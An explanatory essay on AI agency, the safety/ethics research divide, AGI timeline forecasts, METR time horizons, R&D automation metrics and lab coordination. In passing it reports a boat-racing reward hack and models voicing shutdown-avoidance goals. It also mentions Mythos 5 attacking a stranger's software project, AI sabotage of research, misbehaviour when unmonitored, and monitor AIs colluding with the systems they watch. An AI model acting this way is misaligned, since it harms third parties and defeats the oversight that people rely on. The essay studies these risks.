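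Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose queries, read the papers and take notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues don't count a factory robot as an agent, even if it runs for months without an operator, because it affects only the product it makes.

They expect several kinds of harm, though they don't list extinction among them. Some harms are slow and spread across society. For example, a recommendation system that aims at long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users want. People may also lose collective control, because they hand over more and more decisions to AI or because a small "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors gains power through it. Other harms are hard to predict. Researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting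 points without finishing the race. Language models with more reinforcement learning also more often express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown, though the researchers caution that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it.

They also answer the complaint about responsibility. Employers who hire negligently can be liable for harm their employees cause, and a company can likewise be responsible for a system that acts as its agent. They agree with critics that talk of AI agency often hides human choices and exploitative labour, but they conclude that people who rule out AI agency altogether won't notice when they are giving up their own agency.

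Another objection was that deployed AI often doesn't work, so companies would have little reason to adopt more agentic systems. Chan and colleagues replied that hype and investment would overcome this barrier, as they had before. Their prediction has been right so far. The models that UK AISI tested in 2026 carried out long tasks by themselves, and one of them attacked a third party's software project while doing its task.

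Chan's threshold metric also reappears in the paper, framed for its audience. Society could agree on a level of agency above which nobody may use a system in sectors such as health care or criminal justice. The researchers compare this with earlier campaigns by fairness researchers against applications such as predicting criminality with AI. A reader could support such a limit without an opinion about AGI.

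### Attending each other's conferences

The episode's suggestion that the safety and ethics camps attend each other's conferences turns Chan's approach into general advice. The two camps were still far apart in 2025. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also argue that contact depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest co-authorship links between the camps. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

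In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what safety and ethics researchers write about each other's fields. They collected 3,555 papers, half from safety research and half from FAccT and a similar ethics conference, had a language model classify them, and checked all the unusual cases themselves. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field, but these include papers on narrow technical problems that had no reason to mention it, so the figure is a poor measure of hostility. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's framing outright, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. Safety papers more often tried to connect the two fields (2.1% against 1.2%), although the safety community was blamed in the episode for the lack of bridges.

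Going to the same conferences may not be enough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say groups can share a venue and still fail to engage with each other's ideas. They found more papers that discussed the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them (72) than papers that brought them together (59). They recommend working on shared problems but doubt that the communities need to merge, since separate research can find things that the other community would miss. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

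Evaluations would be a good problem for the two fields to work on together, because researchers in both already study inflated benchmarks, test questions that leak into training data, and metrics that measure the wrong thing. A FAccT researcher who doubts existential risk can still judge whether a test of deception measures deception. If sceptics helped to design the test, its results would be harder to dismiss.

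### Whether visible abilities persuade the public

At 25:38 Trazzi's heading is that the growing visibility of AI's capabilities to the public might not be enough. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, provide a partial test. In August 2026 they put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. They disagreed widely about the near future:

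| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work | 5% (workers) | over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover | 28% (workers) | 75% |

Agreeing on what AI can do now doesn't make people agree on where it will lead. Experience may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and US adults. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the US adults said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. The staff also chose to work at Anthropic and have a financial interest in AI's success, which could make them too optimistic. The survey is only indirect evidence about existential risk, because these questions are about science and work.

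The public is already uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, barely up from 50% a year earlier despite rapid progress. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears, the most common were job loss (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%). Ngo's examples of clearly worrying abilities were hacking and deception. But a test in which a model did a bookkeeper's entire job might alarm more people than one in which it deceived its testers, even though the deception would matter more to somebody worried about existential risk.

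Alarming people also doesn't guarantee that they will make a decision. The FLI letter made headlines around the world in 2023 but had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

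## AGI timelines and the difficulty of coordination

The sooner AGI might arrive, the sooner companies and governments need to reach a decision. In his heading at 33:04, Trazzi describes timelines as uncertain and "anchored by vibes". People anchor when they stay close to the first number they hear. If most of a researcher's friends say 2035, she may start from that date and shift it a little after each new model, without ever making her own estimate.

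Forecasters seem to revise their AGI timelines in the same direction at about the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, they mostly brought their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and pushed them back in 2025, and in early 2026 everyone who changed a date brought it closer. They may have been reacting to the same models. But careful forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they would already have made the revision.

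### Chan's forecast

In his undated statement for FLI, which lists him at Mila, Chan explains why he puts the chance of AGI before 2035 above 30%. He thinks AGI will probably come from language models or systems built on them. He expects scaling (training larger models with more computing and data) to be the main requirement. He also partly defers to Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" report, which uses biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI.

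His remaining reason is, as he admits, an intuition. It seemed to him that text-generating models had come about as far since 2012 as they still had to go. If he wrote that in 2022 and progress kept the same pace, AGI would arrive in about 2032. But nobody can measure either distance. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores are related to capability but can distort it badly.

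Chan also saw no alignment solution on track for 2035. A solution, in his view, would have to provide near certainty that an AI will try to do what its overseer intends, or at least enough confidence that nobody would expect it to turn on people for a very long time. He thinks this probably requires major work on what goals and agency are, and that methods that only work in experiments might fail on an actual AGI. No developer meets that standard in 2026, as Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project showed. Some safety researchers would call the standard too high, since people rely on many technologies without near certainty. Chan could answer that few of those technologies might outcompete the people who made them.

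The episode spent two minutes on dates, then focused on agency, strategic awareness and planning as the abilities that matter. Strategic awareness is roughly a system's understanding of how power over people and resources would help it reach its goals. A system with all three abilities could be dangerous before it matched people at most cognitive work. A system that answered every exam question might not be dangerous if it never pursued anything. Developers can also test for these abilities now, which they cannot do with a predicted date.

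### What measurement has added

METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Barnes's team, measures something close to the ability to plan and act. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes on half its attempts. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 and 197 days over the whole record.

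Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. At 197 days the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, at 131 days by 6.9, and at 3.6 months by ten. A working month is about 170 hours, so the best models are 2.65 doublings away from it:

27 × 2^2.65 ≈ 170.

That would take about ten months at the latest rate and seventeen months at the slowest of the three rates. The result still wouldn't be a one-month AGI in Ngo's sense, because that would also have to handle tasks that a program can't grade.

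METR tested models on some hard-to-score tasks. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes years to become clear. Models are still improving on hard-to-score tasks, so a forecaster has to judge how long their performance on these tasks will lag behind.

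The forecasts of 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, as a student | AGI, not further defined | Over 30% before 2035 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that outdoes top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
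| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The panel's milestone, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, the panelists were predicting when most of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100, and on that condition a quarter chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians is only a rough guide, but it gives

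0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050.

These experts are therefore more cautious than Chan was, although his looser term makes the comparison inexact.

The panel was too cautious about the near term. It also predicted the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to suspect that the later dates are also too late. But forecasters can underrate AI at software and still be right that law, sales and management will take decades.

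The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move much faster. It forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November all the group's forecasters came to expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

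Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the testers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is far better informed than a hunch, but people who use it still have to trust METR's judgement.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then speed up until it produced superintelligence. That would require better AI to do more research, the research to produce better AI, and the cycle to keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing. A doubling of speed from added labour refutes the strongest claims that experiments would run out of computing, but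 the shortage could come later, and no test has yet settled whether it would.

### Measuring the automation of research

A recent paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), proposes fourteen metrics that companies could track as AI takes over the work of building AI, but does not forecast a date for AGI.

| Source of data | What companies would record |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; misalignment tests; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given score |
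| Staff surveys | How much AI speeds up work; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take with and without human approval |

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automating research could narrow the gap, because AI leaves detailed logs and frees people to review them. It could also widen the gap if AI produces more work than people can read, or if researchers lose the practical knowledge they need to spot errors.

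No single metric is enough. A company might employ more researchers just before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, so headcount alone would be misleading. A count of sabotage attempts leaves out undetected ones. But if AI's part in major decisions grew while defects in its work became more common, that would be a serious warning, even though each figure is imperfect.

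As a student, Chan wanted metrics with an agreed threshold. His later paper with colleagues, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), supplies much better metrics but doesn't name a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI now report some similar measures. According to the paper, neither company has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits, so the companies still have to agree on one.

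### Alignment as a public good

One reason they might not, according to the heading at 37:15, is that alignment is a public good and coordination is difficult. In an example of this difficulty, which isn't from the episode, five labs can each spend 10 on safety research that is worth 4 to every lab, including the one that pays. If k labs pay, each lab that pays nets 4k − 10 and each lab that doesn't nets 4k.

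| Labs that pay | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | no such lab |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | no such lab | 0 |

Each project costs 10 and creates 20 of value, so the five labs do best as a group if all of them pay. But a lab that pays 10 gets back only 4, so it is 6 better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, each ends with 0 instead of 10.

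David Dalrymple, who until recently directed the British government-funded Safeguarded AI programme, disputes the premise. He argues on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that misaligned products don't sell, so the market favours alignment. In the example, suppose safety research also brings the lab that does it extra sales worth s. Paying is then worthwhile whenever

4 + s > 10, or s > 6.

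With s at 7, every lab would pay without any agreement.

How large s is depends on what customers notice. They notice an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files, which gives labs a strong incentive to fix it. They are much less likely to notice a model that misbehaves once in a million uses or only when it detects no monitoring. And the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked wasn't the customer. Market pressure will probably reduce everyday unreliability but do little about the dangers that worried Chan.

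The example also fits research better than restraint. Any lab can use published research, even if some rivals contributed nothing. When the danger is a catastrophe that one reckless lab could cause alone, four careful labs may achieve very little. Change the example so that precautions cost 10 and bring every lab 20, but only if all five take them. Nobody now gains by being the exception, yet a lab may still refuse because it doubts the others. If it thinks each of its four rivals will comply with independent probability p, taking precautions pays only when

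20 × p^4 > 10, or p > 0.84.

A lab that trusts each rival 80% would hold back, although all five want the same outcome.

### Agreeing on a line

The agreement on precautions that Barnes proposed in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* addresses this kind of doubt. In the example, the agreement raises p, but only if the labs can check one another's results and a dangerous model can't easily score below the line.

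OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal of this sort on 30 November 2026. They suggested that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Chan's threshold would stop a lab from deploying a model, whereas OpenAI's limits are closer to Barnes's version, in which reaching the threshold triggers agreed precautions.

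The yardstick they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower one.

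Perplexity does well on two of Ngo's criteria, since labs can calculate it exactly and it changes gradually as models improve. But few people outside the field would find a low perplexity frightening. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised more serious objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

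The push towards reinforcement learning matters most because this training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab near the agreement's limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and do more reinforcement learning instead. The lab would stay within the agreement while improving the model's agency and planning, which the episode treated as the real concern.

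Lewis's missing scale is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a threshold only requires labs to rank models reliably, whereas a claim about how far AI exceeds people requires measuring the distance between them. Labs could also agree on thresholds for several measures at once, such as time horizons, hacking tests and some of Chan's metrics, so that a model gaming one measure would probably still exceed the threshold on another. This would make the agreement more complicated and give labs more to argue about.

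On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue in the meantime. The estimate doesn't count whatever Anthropic learns about safety in those weeks, but it suggests that one company acting alone can postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly.

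State legislators have started to impose some duties on every large developer in their states. California and New York have laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Chan's statement is more hopeful about coordination than the episode's heading. He points out that people have coordinated on nuclear and biological weapons. However, governments controlled most of that work and didn't sell the results to the public, as AI companies do. Chan also thinks the world will probably need a global, democratically accountable body to handle the use of AGI, because alignment doesn't prevent misuse or conflict.

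### Solved by 2040

In the episode's thought experiment, people assume a solution in 2040 and work backwards to name the steps they expect to matter. Trazzi's outline doesn't record the answers. Chan puts the chance of AGI arriving before 2035 at more than 30%. In those cases, a solution in 2040 would come at least five years late, unless people hold off building AGI or keep early systems under control by other means. Success in 2040 therefore needs slow progress, coordination or luck as well as good research. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, researchers might have only a year before AI takes over much of the research. That could help if AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, but Chan and colleagues suspect safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

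### Dignity

The episode's heading on dignity probably echoes *Death with Dignity*, an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people should aim to improve the odds anyway. He measured dignity in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds of survival, so moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 earns a bit, as does moving from an even chance to two in three. A researcher can follow this rule without believing that success is likely. Yudkowsky also warned readers against abandoning ordinary ethics for desperate schemes.

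The rule can protect people from despair, and under it a lab gets credit even for a delay of two days. It could also discourage people who hear only the prediction of failure. Curtis Huebner, then head of alignment at the open research group EleutherAI, had written a blunt comment rejecting the post, but he shared most of its pessimism. When he discussed the post with Trazzi in July 2023, he put the chance of doom at 90% and his median date for AGI at around 2028.

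### Cooperation between AI systems

Near the end of the episode, the problem of coordination came up again, this time between AI systems that control resources. Suppose, as an illustration, that two systems hold 50 units each, and a fight would destroy 40 of the 100 and leave the winner with 60. If their chances are equal, each expects 30 from fighting but keeps 50 if they don't fight. But if each wrongly believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 54 and attacks. Highly capable systems can make this mistake if they have reason to hide their strength from each other, and the fight would also hurt people who depend on those resources.

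Aligning each system with its owner doesn't remove the danger, since loyal agents can still fight on behalf of rival owners. To avoid this, the agents would need trustworthy information about each other and promises they can enforce. The agent identifiers that Chan discussed on AXRP would help with promises, because an agent can't hold a partner to its word if the partner can come back under a new name. People would also want to limit this cooperation in some cases, because they are safer if an AI that monitors another doesn't make deals with it.
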